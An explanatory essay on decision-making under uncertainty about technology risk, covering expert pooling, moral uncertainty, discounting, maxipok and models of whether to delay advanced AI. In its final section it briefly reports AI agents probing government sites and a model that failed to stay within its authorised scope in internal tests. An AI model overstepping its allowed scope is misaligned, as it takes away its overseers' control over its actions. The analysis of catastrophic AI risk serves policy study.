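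The organisers of a panel also make value judgements. Roussos argues that pooling depends on these judgements because someone has to choose the rule for scoring experts. Suppose one expert gave an event on the test a probability of 0.1 per cent, another gave it 1 per cent, and the event happened. A common rule that squares the error gives them almost the same penalty, 0.998 and 0.980, while a logarithmic rule gives them 6.9 and 4.6. Organisers who think it especially bad for an expert to be nearly certain that a real danger doesn't exist have a reason to choose the logarithmic rule, and this will change whose estimates count most.

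### Acting on a divided panel

The agency can take a precaution without resolving the experts' disagreement if the precaution is worth its cost even on the lowest estimate. Cheap precautions against AI meet this condition, because even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives in a world of 8 billion people.

When the choice does depend on which experts are right, pooling their probabilities and choosing the option with the highest expected value is suitable if the experts have good records on similar questions, as weather forecasters do, and if reasonable changes in the weight given to each expert do not change the choice. The panel of ten biologists does not meet the second condition, because the two ways of pooling their estimates lead to opposite decisions.

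If the agency has no good basis for weights, it can use the whole range of estimates with maximin expected utility. If two equally credible experts estimate 0.1 and 10 per cent, releasing the worm has an expected utility of 8.99 or −91 respectively, so under this rule the agency should keep the worm. But the most extreme estimate then decides the outcome, so a lone alarmist can again veto the release. The agency therefore needs a condition for including an estimate in the range, such as a detailed supporting argument that other specialists have tried and failed to refute. As with any standard of evidence, it should set the condition in advance.

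More inquiry is best when the experts disagree about something they can safely test. If the agency thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right, the pooled probability is 5.05 per cent and it should keep the worm, for a utility of 0. If it could first find out who is right, it would release the worm in one case, for a utility of 8.99, and keep it in the other, so its expected utility would be half of 8.99, or about 4.5. A conclusive study is therefore worth up to that much.

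Inquiry is even more important when people disagree about who the experts are, because the agency does not know whose estimates to pool or include in the range. It can divide the question and run safe trials until people agree on whom to ask about each part. If it has to act before then, it should prefer a reversible option, since it may later find it listened to the wrong people.

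## Not knowing how to value the outcomes

Two officials can accept everything the experts tell them about a technology and still disagree about whether to allow it, because they value its effects differently. One official can also be torn between her own values. According to Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, in *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, a person has value uncertainty when she cannot decide how to rank the values that matter to a decision, or how far apart they are. In a dispute over closing a nuclear power plant, for example, she may care about safety, cheap energy and industrial competitiveness without knowing how much of one she would give up for another. She may not even be sure what "safety" should mean. (Bradley and Drechsler call uncertainty of this sort normative.)

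People usually find it easier to rank catastrophes than to say how much worse one is than another. Nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be worse than a disaster that most people survive, but they disagree about how much worse. A ranking alone rarely settles the choice. *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty* (Welch, 2017) offers a method for people who can say only which of two states is more plausible and which of two outcomes is better. The method selects an option if both comparisons favour it, or if one does and the other is a tie, but gives no answer if they favour different options. The comparisons usually conflict for a dangerous technology, because it is more likely to be safe than not, but avoiding a catastrophe matters more than gaining the benefit.

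### How much worse extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the smaller war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion and the larger one only 80 million more. But the larger war would also prevent all future births. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) calculates that if humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of lasting as long as a typical mammal species, we should expect another 10 to 20 trillion people.

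Philosophers disagree about whether these possible people count. On the total view, adding a person with a good life makes the world better, so extinction loses the value of all those lives. On person-affecting views, creating a new person is morally neutral. On critical-level views, a new life counts as good only if its wellbeing is above a certain level. Someone can also object strongly to extinction without counting the lives it would prevent. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, and others who value humanity's survival for its own sake.

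Whether to allow a technology can depend on how much future people count. Suppose a new technology would save a billion lives but has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. If a billion lives is one unit of value, the benefit is 1. If only people now alive count, extinction is a loss of 8. If future people count equally, and there would be about 8 trillion of them, the loss is about 8,000.

| Who counts | Loss from extinction | Value of allowing the technology |
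|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 | 1 − 0.01×8 = +0.92 |
| Future people too | 8,000 | 1 − 0.01×8,000 = −79 |

Both theories would reject the technology if the chance of extinction were above 12.5 per cent, and both would allow it if the chance were below 1 in 8,000. Officials do not need to settle who counts unless the chance is between those figures, where the theories disagree.

### Discounting later harm

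Economists usually give later benefits and harms less weight than present ones. If the discount rate is d per year, they divide a harm that will happen in t years by (1 + d)ᵗ. At a rate of 3 per cent, one death today counts as much as 2.6 million deaths in 500 years.

Economists discount the future for several reasons, not all of which apply to deaths. People in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them, but this does not make their lives less valuable. A later harm may also never happen because nobody will be left to suffer it. The economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1 per cent for this in his 2006 review of climate change. Some economists also discount later wellbeing just because it is later. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey thought this indefensible, while others, including Nordhaus, prefer rates that fit how people save and invest.

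If the 8 trillion future people are born at a steady 80 million a year for 100,000 years, then at a discount rate of 1 per cent they count for as much as 8 billion people today. The loss from extinction falls from 8,000 to about 16, and the technology has a value of +0.84. Even at Stern's 0.1 per cent, the loss is only about 88 and the value is +0.12. An official could therefore reverse the decision by adopting a rate that looks like a technical detail. She should also check whether the figure of 8 trillion already allows for the chance that humanity dies out early, because discounting for that chance would then count it twice.

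### Basic needs, lasting values and reversible choices

An official also has to consider whose values to use. She could go by her own, by those of her country's citizens or by those of everyone the technology might harm. Many of the people whom a nuclear waste store might harm have not been born, and nobody can ask them what they care about. In *Decision making under great uncertainty*, Hansson suggests three strategies:

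- Rely on basic needs. Whatever people in the year 3000 think of art or religion, they will almost certainly want food, health and a chance to go on living.
- Study how values have changed in the past, and rely on those that have lasted.
- Choose options that people can reverse, so that a later generation with other values can undo them.

These strategies are a good guide to decisions about nuclear waste. They give the government a strong reason to keep radioactive material out of drinking water and some reason to let later generations reopen the storage site.

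One objection to relying on long-lasting values, reversible choices and basic needs is that they favour the status quo. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, so an official in 1700 who trusted long-lasting values would have had a reason to keep it. Smallpox eradication was meant to be irreversible, so a strict preference for reversible choices would have counted against it. The objection is fair if someone uses lasting values or reversibility alone. But the status quo did not meet the basic needs of enslaved people or people with smallpox, so an official who put those needs first would have supported both abolition and eradication.

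The strategies are less helpful for deciding how bad extinction would be. Only people who exist at some time have needs, so we can't use a list of needs to decide whether someone who is never born has lost anything. Extinction's irreversibility counts heavily against it, since nobody would be left to undo it. But if the government forbids the technology, the billion deaths it would have prevented are irreversible too.

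### Following one theory or weighing several

Philosophers use "moral uncertainty" for not knowing which ethical theory is correct. Hermerén and colleagues distinguish this from value uncertainty, because someone who has never heard of an ethical theory can still be unsure how to rank safety and cheap energy. Suppose an official is unsure whether future people count, and let c be her credence, or degree of belief, that they do.

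She could follow the theory she finds most credible, a rule that *Moral Uncertainty* calls "My Favorite Theory". She would then reject the technology only if c were above 50 per cent. The rule is easy to use and does not require her to compare amounts of value across theories.

The results of following one's favourite theory depend on how one counts theories, however. In one of the book's examples, Sophie has a 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill one person to save ten, and a 40 per cent credence in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 30 per cent. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite, so she must change her decision, although both versions of utilitarianism still require her to kill. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, would treat theories as one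 only if Sophie is certain that she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that people would then have hundreds of theories, each with a tiny credence. Someone might give 2 per cent to utilitarianism and 1 per cent to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She would have to follow utilitarianism even if all 98 versions of prioritarianism conflicted with it.

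A decision-maker can avoid this problem by adding up her credences and choosing the option most likely to be right, but this still ignores how wrong each option might be. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters and that it doesn't. Giving all her medicine to a human patient is extremely wrong on the first view, and giving it all to the chimpanzee is extremely wrong on the second. Dividing it is slightly wrong on both, so it seems the sensible choice, although she is certain that it is not the best one.

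MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore propose to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours choosing it. The formula is the one for expected utility, with the chooser's credence in each theory (c) as the probability and the option's choiceworthiness on that theory (CW) as the utility:

expected choiceworthiness of A = c₁×CW₁(A) + c₂×CW₂(A) + … + cₙ×CWₙ(A)

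For the technology, this is

0.92×(1 − c) − 79c,

which is negative when c is above about 1.2 per cent. An official who is 98 per cent sure that future people do not count should therefore reject the technology, whereas if she followed her favourite theory she would allow it.

The main argument is that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. It can be reasonable to bet on things that are not a matter of chance, such as mathematical truths, so the fact that moral truths are not a matter of chance is a weak objection. For example, if you have not worked out the 1,000th digit of π, it is reasonable to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7. In another example, Sophie is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a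 person. If the two kinds of doubt required different decision rules, finding out which kind she had before ordering lunch could be worth a great deal to her, which seems absurd.

The rule is more useful when a compromise is available. Suppose engineers could build a safer version of the technology that would save 800 million lives and carry a 0.015 per cent risk of extinction.

| | Only people now alive count | Future people count too |
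|---|---|---|
| Allow the original version | +0.92 | −79 |
| Allow only the safer version | +0.80 | −0.40 |
| Forbid both | 0 | 0 |

Neither theory ranks the safer version first, so someone who follows only one of them will never choose it. But it has the highest expected choiceworthiness for any c between about 0.15 and 67 per cent, so officials with very different views could agree on it.

### Comparing amounts of value across theories

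These calculations treat one unit of value as the same amount on both theories. Critics doubt that this makes sense. A theory's ranking of options and gambles fixes the ratios between its differences in value, but not the size of its unit, just as we can record the same temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we divide every number in the second theory by 1,000, the theory still recommends the same choices. But allowing the original version now scores −0.079 instead of −79, and the credence at which the official should forbid it rises from 1.2 to 92 per cent.

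The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed setting the units neutrally by giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. With these units, an official who can only allow or forbid the original version should forbid it when c is above 50 per cent, as under the favourite-theory rule. If the safer version is also available, it is the best choice for any c between about 12 and 99 per cent. The case for the compromise is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of units than the choice between allowing and forbidding the original version.

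Giving every theory the same range of value has an odd consequence, though. MacAskill and his co-authors compare a theory that counts only humans with one that also counts each animal as half a human. A world of 100 humans and 800 animals has a value of 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. If the second theory is scaled down to the same range as the first, the 100 humans are worth only 20 on it. But someone who starts to care about animals may care about humans as much as before and think that more is at stake overall.

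A better method, where it works, is to find something the theories agree on. Both theories about the technology agree on the value of a living person, which is a good reason for using 8 and 8,000. The method does not always give a consistent answer. Suppose a utilitarian values a life by its length and a prioritarian by the square root of its length. Nine more years for a 16-year-old are worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. For a 64-year-old, they are worth 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating each possible unit as a separate version of the theory and dividing one's credence among the versions. This makes the calculation possible, but someone unsure about the unit may have no good basis for those credences either.

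Even if the comparison is sound, one theory may swamp the others, deciding nearly every choice despite a low credence. The book accepts that the total view will do this in almost any decision that affects humanity's long-term future, but replies that nobody would count swamping against a factual hypothesis. Before physicists had done the calculations, Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere would have swamped every other consideration, but that was no reason to say that the destruction of the planet would matter less. This is a fair defence of the large numbers, but the physicists could then reduce the probability of Teller's hypothesis by calculation, and no similar calculation could show that future people do not count. A low credence in the total view may therefore go on deciding such choices indefinitely, which raises the problem of fanaticism.

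The official must also include theories that favour the opposite choice. Some anti-natalists, for example, think that the bad in life outweighs the good. Suppose that she gives 2 per cent to the theory on which extinction loses 8,000, 1 per cent to a theory on which it gains 8,000, and the remaining 97 per cent to the theory that counts only people now alive. Allowing the original version then scores

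0.97×0.92 − 0.02×79 + 0.01×81 ≈ +0.12,

so she should allow it, although without the 1 per cent she would reject it. MacAskill and his co-authors found the same difficulty with eating meat. It had looked like a choice with moral risk only on one side, until they considered views on which it is good to bring fairly happy farm animals into existence.

### A moral parliament

Bostrom and Ord proposed a rule that gives less power to high-stakes moral theories. An official using the rule imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. A theory with 51 per cent of the seats would otherwise win every vote, so the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

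Suppose c is 50 per cent. If the delegates make no deal, the original version and a complete ban each have a 50 per cent chance. The delegates for people now alive then expect a score of 0.46, and the delegates for future people expect −39.5. The safer version gives them 0.80 and −0.40, so both groups gain by agreeing to it. Each group compares only its own scores, so nobody has to find a common unit.

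The result depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If the default were a ban, the delegates for future people would refuse the safer version, because −0.40 is worse for them than 0. A small minority also has little influence. If c were 1 per cent, the delegates for people now alive could expect 0.91 from the lottery and would reject the safer version, unless the minority offered them something in another decision. The minority's limited influence prevents swamping, but it also means that delegates for a low-credence theory can do little to stop an outcome that is disastrous by that theory's standards.

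### Maxipok

Bostrom has proposed maxipok, a much simpler rule for people who want to do good impartially. As the research organisation Forethought describes it in *Beyond Existential Risk*, the rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or of the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Forethought notes that he offers maxipok as a rule of thumb.

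If extinction is the only such catastrophe that the technology could cause, the chance of an OK outcome is 99 per cent with the original version, 99.985 per cent with the safer one and 100 per cent with a ban, so maxipok favours the ban. It would do so even if the technology saved 7 billion lives and had only a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. But if extinction is a loss of 8,000 units, expected value favours allowing that technology, with a score of 7 − 0.008. Expected value supports maxipok's choice here only if future people count and there could be vastly more of them. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, extinction would be a loss of 10 million units and the technology would score 7 − 10, or −3.

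*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argues that many theories of value give enormous weight to even small reductions in existential risk. But the case for the maxipok rule is strongest on the total view, with no discounting and no limit on how much good or bad can add up. A person-affecting theory, or even a low discount rate, can remove most of the loss that the rule depends on.

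Maxipok also treats all OK outcomes alike. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that this requires futures to be either very good or very bad, whatever we do. Suppose that the best possible future is worth 100, that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that futures without catastrophe are worth 10 on average. Raising the chance to 91 per cent adds only 0.1 to the expected value, while raising the average worth of those futures to 12 adds 1.8. Maxipok would still favour raising the chance, which would be right if those futures were all worth nearly 100.

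A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against Maxipok* replied that most events with predictable effects on the very long term would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could have had. Such events would then count as existential catastrophes themselves. This defends the rule in many cases but makes it less simple than it looked, because people who apply it have to judge which futures are good enough.

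### Whose values the rule builds in

Cremer and Kemp object that this definition of existential risk builds in the values of one small group. They call the approach "techno-utopian" and trace it to three beliefs: that technology should allow people to develop into beings with better lives, that we should maximise total wellbeing, and that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. In an early paper, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

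Cremer and Kemp give some evidence that few people share these beliefs. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and only some consequentialists want to maximise total wellbeing. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association surveyed in 2007, 90 per cent were male. Neither survey asked the general public about extinction, and Cremer and Kemp say that much more research is needed on what people want from the far future.

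To avoid choosing one group's values, Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot tell which risks threaten humanity's potential until they have decided what that potential is. For example, someone who hopes to overcome the limits of human biology would see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone who fears new weapons would see it as protection. They also doubt that the rules for moral uncertainty solve the problem, because the total view tends to outweigh other views once the future population is large.

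Some researchers recommend studying extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of the far future, and letting a wider public decide which risks are worth taking. The separation is useful because scientists can estimate the chance that mirror bacteria would kill most people without agreeing on the value of people not yet born.

Defenders of existential-risk research have two good replies. A view can be unpopular and correct, as Cremer and Kemp accept, and people not yet born can't vote, so if living voters ignore them, the procedure in effect counts only living people. The criticism also applies much less to preventing extinction than to preventing technological stagnation, because people with many different values want humanity to survive. But these replies don't show that a government may impose a 1.2 per cent threshold on citizens who reject the theory behind it. An official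 who uses expected choiceworthiness for her private decisions still needs a reason to use her own credences in a public decision. It seems better for her to publish the result under each theory and let an accountable body choose.

### How large the stakes are

David Thorstad, another philosopher, objects to the size of the numbers. In the podcast episode *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, he discusses two of his criticisms: estimates mix up the risk over all of history with the risk in a single period, and they leave out the other dangers that would remain (background risk).

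If there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, a project that added 1 in 100 million to the chance of all these people living would be worth 100 million lives. But humanity might have to last about a billion years, or 10 million centuries, to reach that number. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, it would need an average extinction risk of no more than about 1 in 540,000 per century, which a project that makes only this century safer cannot achieve.

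A simple model makes the problem clearer. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth 8 units, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected number of centuries is then

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

If r is 1 in 1,000, humanity can expect 999 more centuries, so extinction now would be a loss of about 8,000, as the theory that counts future people assumes. Cremer and Kemp report that Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6. If that were the risk of extinction in every century, humanity could expect only five more centuries and the loss would be 40. The original version of the technology would then score 1 − 0.4, or +0.6. The official should then allow it even if she were certain that future people count as much as we do.

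In this model, removing all of this century's risk and leaving later risks unchanged would raise the expected number of centuries from (1 − r)/r to 1/r. The gain is one century whatever the value of r, so a higher level of risk does not make removing this century's risk more valuable.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next century or so, for example because it learns to control its most dangerous technologies. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 1,000 in every later one, extinction now would be a loss of about 6,700. Thorstad doubts that there is enough evidence for this hypothesis. The risk would have to fall a long way and then stay low for a very long time, even though new technologies may keep creating dangers.

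The official does not have to believe the hypothesis for it to affect her decision. Let p be her credence in a time of perils, and suppose that otherwise the risk stays at 1 in 6. The expected loss from extinction is

40×(1 − p) + 6,700p,

and she should reject the technology if this is above 100, which it is when p is above about 0.9 per cent. Thorstad's argument therefore changes her decision only if she is almost certain that the danger will stay high, or if she refuses to let such a small credence decide the matter.

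## Deciding under several uncertainties at once: whether to delay more capable AI

Companies are trying to build AI systems that can do most tasks better than people can. A government deciding whether to delay these systems faces all four kinds of uncertainty at once. It does not know what forms a delay could take or whether anyone would comply. It does not know how much danger a delay would remove, or which experts to believe about the danger. It also does not know how to weigh people who would gain from AI soon against people who may never be born.

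### Ways to delay

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tried some of the options in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it announced a wider pause and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

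These were all cases of active postponement if OpenAI used the time to look for better safeguards. The training pauses delayed the development of more capable models, while the shelved release delayed the use of a model that already existed. Delaying a release may improve safety more per month than pausing training, because researchers can test the finished model instead of guessing what it will be like.

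Also in September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Letting development continue while outsiders look for reasons to stop is close to semi-closure, but it qualifies only if the companies can go back. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded or take back a method that its rivals have learned.

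Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). In the same year, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) described the leading companies' policies as containing "firm pre-commitments to halt or withhold deployment" when the required safeguards are missing.

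One reasonable defence of Anthropic's change is that a company that pauses when its rivals are level with it may remove hardly any danger, because they will soon build the same system. But the new condition excuses the company from pausing when the race is closest, which is when it has most reason to skip precautions. Anyone who had counted on the pledge was treating Anthropic's future choice as settled, when they needed to predict it. Mengesha explains that such pledges are fragile because the company that slows down bears the disadvantages, while everyone shares the benefit.

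A pause also works differently depending on who imposes it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on when to launch AI far more capable than people, compares three cases:

| Who pauses | What could end the pause | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company, alone | A competitor catches up | Leads last only a few months, so the pause may be too short to help |
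| One government | The government lifts it | Work moves to other countries, or to the military if the ban exempts it |
| Many governments, by treaty | The parties agree to lift it | Some parties cheat, or the pause becomes permanent |

Bostrom adds that chips and algorithms may go on improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly and more dangerously when it ends. People might also call for a pause too early and be ignored the next time because nothing bad happened. These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom does not estimate their likelihood, so they are mainly a reason to design a pause carefully.

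### How much risk a year's delay has to remove

Suppose that more capable AI would bring the same benefit every year, and measure gains and losses in years of that benefit. A delay of T years then costs T. Let v be the loss from a catastrophe in the same units. If the delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by Δp, it saves Δp×v on average, so it pays when Δp×v is greater than T, or

Δp > T/v.

| Loss from a catastrophe, v | Cut in risk needed for a one-year delay | Cut in risk needed for a five-year delay |
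|---|---|---|
| 40 years of benefit | 2.5 percentage points | 12.5 percentage points |
| 10,000 years of benefit | 0.01 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |

A value of 40 suits someone who counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. A value of 10,000 suits someone who counts future people equally and expects humanity to enjoy the benefit for 10,000 years if nothing goes wrong.

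The value of v also affects how much it matters which experts are right. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and about 3 per cent among specialists. If v is 40, a one-year delay cannot be worthwhile on the superforecasters' figure, even if it removes the whole risk, and on the specialists' figure it has to remove about five-sixths of the risk. If v is 10,000, removing about a fortieth of the risk is enough even on the superforecasters' figure. An official who counts only living people therefore needs to know which group to believe, but the question matters much less to one who counts distant generations.

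The formula assumes that everyone waits. If other countries go ahead, a country that waits may lose the year's benefit and gain no safety. If the chance of this is 50%, waiting is justified only if it would cut risk by twice as much when everyone waits. For a one-year delay when v is 40, that is a cut of 5 percentage points.

### Growth against extinction

The yearly benefit of AI will probably change over time, because AI may make the economy grow faster. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considered this possibility and asked under what conditions society should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI. In the simplest version of his model (summarised in Markus Academy, 2023, a series of online economics lectures), a planner chooses how many years to use AI. More use makes consumption grow faster but raises the chance of extinction. The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied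 by the utility of consumption.

The result depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming richer. Suppose AI would multiply everyone's consumption by 50, and call today's consumption 1. In later work Jones values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at about 180 years of average consumption, which is 4.5 for each of 40 remaining years. At least two formulas for the utility of a year of life fit this figure:

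utility = 4.5 + ln(c) or utility = 5.5 − 1/c

Here c is consumption and ln is the natural logarithm. Both formulas give a utility of 4.5 at today's consumption, and a small rise from that level adds the same utility under both. But under the second, utility can never exceed 5.5, however rich people become. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting for the fiftyfold rise.

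| Formula for utility | Consumption rises fiftyfold | Consumption rises fiftyfold and lives last twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 + ln(c) | 47% | 73% |
| 5.5 − 1/c | 18% | 59% |

As the last column illustrates, relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, a finding Jones calls surprising. People soon have little use for more money, but in these formulas a second lifetime is worth as much as the first.

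Tom Houlden's 2024 summary and extension of *The AI Dilemma* also allows for a pause to work on safety and for economic growth without advanced AI. Houlden finds that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk. In the example with the second formula, if consumption would double without AI, the highest acceptable chance of extinction falls from 18 per cent to about 9 per cent. Anyone who compares a future with AI to the present, instead of to a future without AI, will therefore accept too much risk.

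### What safety is worth to people now alive

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies already place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. He also points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a roughly 0.3 per cent risk of death.

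His main calculation rests on these assumptions:

- AI carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, which arrives once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Society should then spend 15.8 per cent of its output on safety every year for ten years. This would only cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If society also gave weight to one future generation as large as the present one, it should spend 29.5 per cent.

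Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2 per cent for the risk and 0 to 100 per cent for the removable share. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

Jones's argument is weakest on how much the spending would reduce the risk. Statisticians can estimate what people will pay for a safer car, but nobody has measured how far a trillion dollars of research would cut the chance that AI kills everyone. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper's boldness in his *Discussion* of it but noted the "huge uncertainty" about its basic quantities. The average of 8.1 per cent therefore partly reflects the ranges that Jones chose. His argument is more convincing as a reply to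 people who think that only concern for distant generations could justify large spending on safety. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion from standard cost-benefit analysis. They add that the argument from future generations goes too far for a democratic government, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

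Bostrom also counts only people now alive, yet he favours speed. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find ways to stop ageing.

His first model offers a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life when

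(1 − x)×1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, x would have to be below 33 per cent.

In his second model people can wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Each year of waiting, about 1 in 40 people dies and misses the chance of a very long life. Another year is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 2.4 percentage points, almost the same as in the break-even formula with v at 40. The required cut is smaller when the risk is high, because someone who dies while waiting might have died in the launch anyway. The model gives these best waiting times, as the tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* report:

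| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

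If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points. The cut required at that level of risk is about 1.9 points, so a short wait is just worthwhile. If the risk is 5 per cent, the first year removes only half a point, so it is better to launch.

Faster research can shorten the wait because researchers who quickly remove most of the risk have less left to do. There is also little point in waiting when research achieves almost nothing.

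Bostrom then changes several assumptions. If people care less about later years, discounting them at 3 per cent a year, the best wait in the case just described rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, it is better to launch at once. If, in addition, each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, the best wait is 1.1 years. (Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, so some adjustment of this kind seems right.)

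Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then test the system and use it to help them. In one version of the model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. If such a system were available today with a risk of 20 per cent, the best pause before launching it would be 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then pause briefly before using it.

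This advice depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment, when a company has just built an extremely valuable system and its rivals are a few months behind. If the pause is likely to fail, hurrying towards it is a poor plan. Bostrom does not claim that anyone can simply choose the best date, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom also models tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system passes and keep working on it if it fails. Testing always helps in the model, though it can shorten or lengthen the wait. In one scenario, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. In another, it lengthens the wait and lowers the risk. He notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing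 to act on the results.

### Objections to Bostrom

In the essay *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, counting people's wellbeing instead of what they want, and saying nothing about their consent. Haggstrom thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also expects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

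The first complaint affects the numbers most. Raising v from 40 to 10,000 makes the required cut in risk 250 times smaller. A risk of 5 per cent that falls by a tenth each year then justifies a wait of decades, whereas in Bostrom's table the best choice is to launch now. Bostrom says that he counts only existing people and that he would not defend that view as the whole truth. In reply to readers, he suggests that it could be one "caucus" in a moral parliament. This is a fair use of the model, but his results then reflect only one of the moral views that the parliament would have to weigh before deciding.

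Another reader objected that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to gamble everything on a faint hope of immortality. This is overstated, because in Bostrom's first model the gamble is worthwhile only with at least about a 3 per cent chance of success. But the objection still largely holds, because few people would think a 3 per cent chance of long life for themselves could justify a 97 per cent chance of ending humanity.

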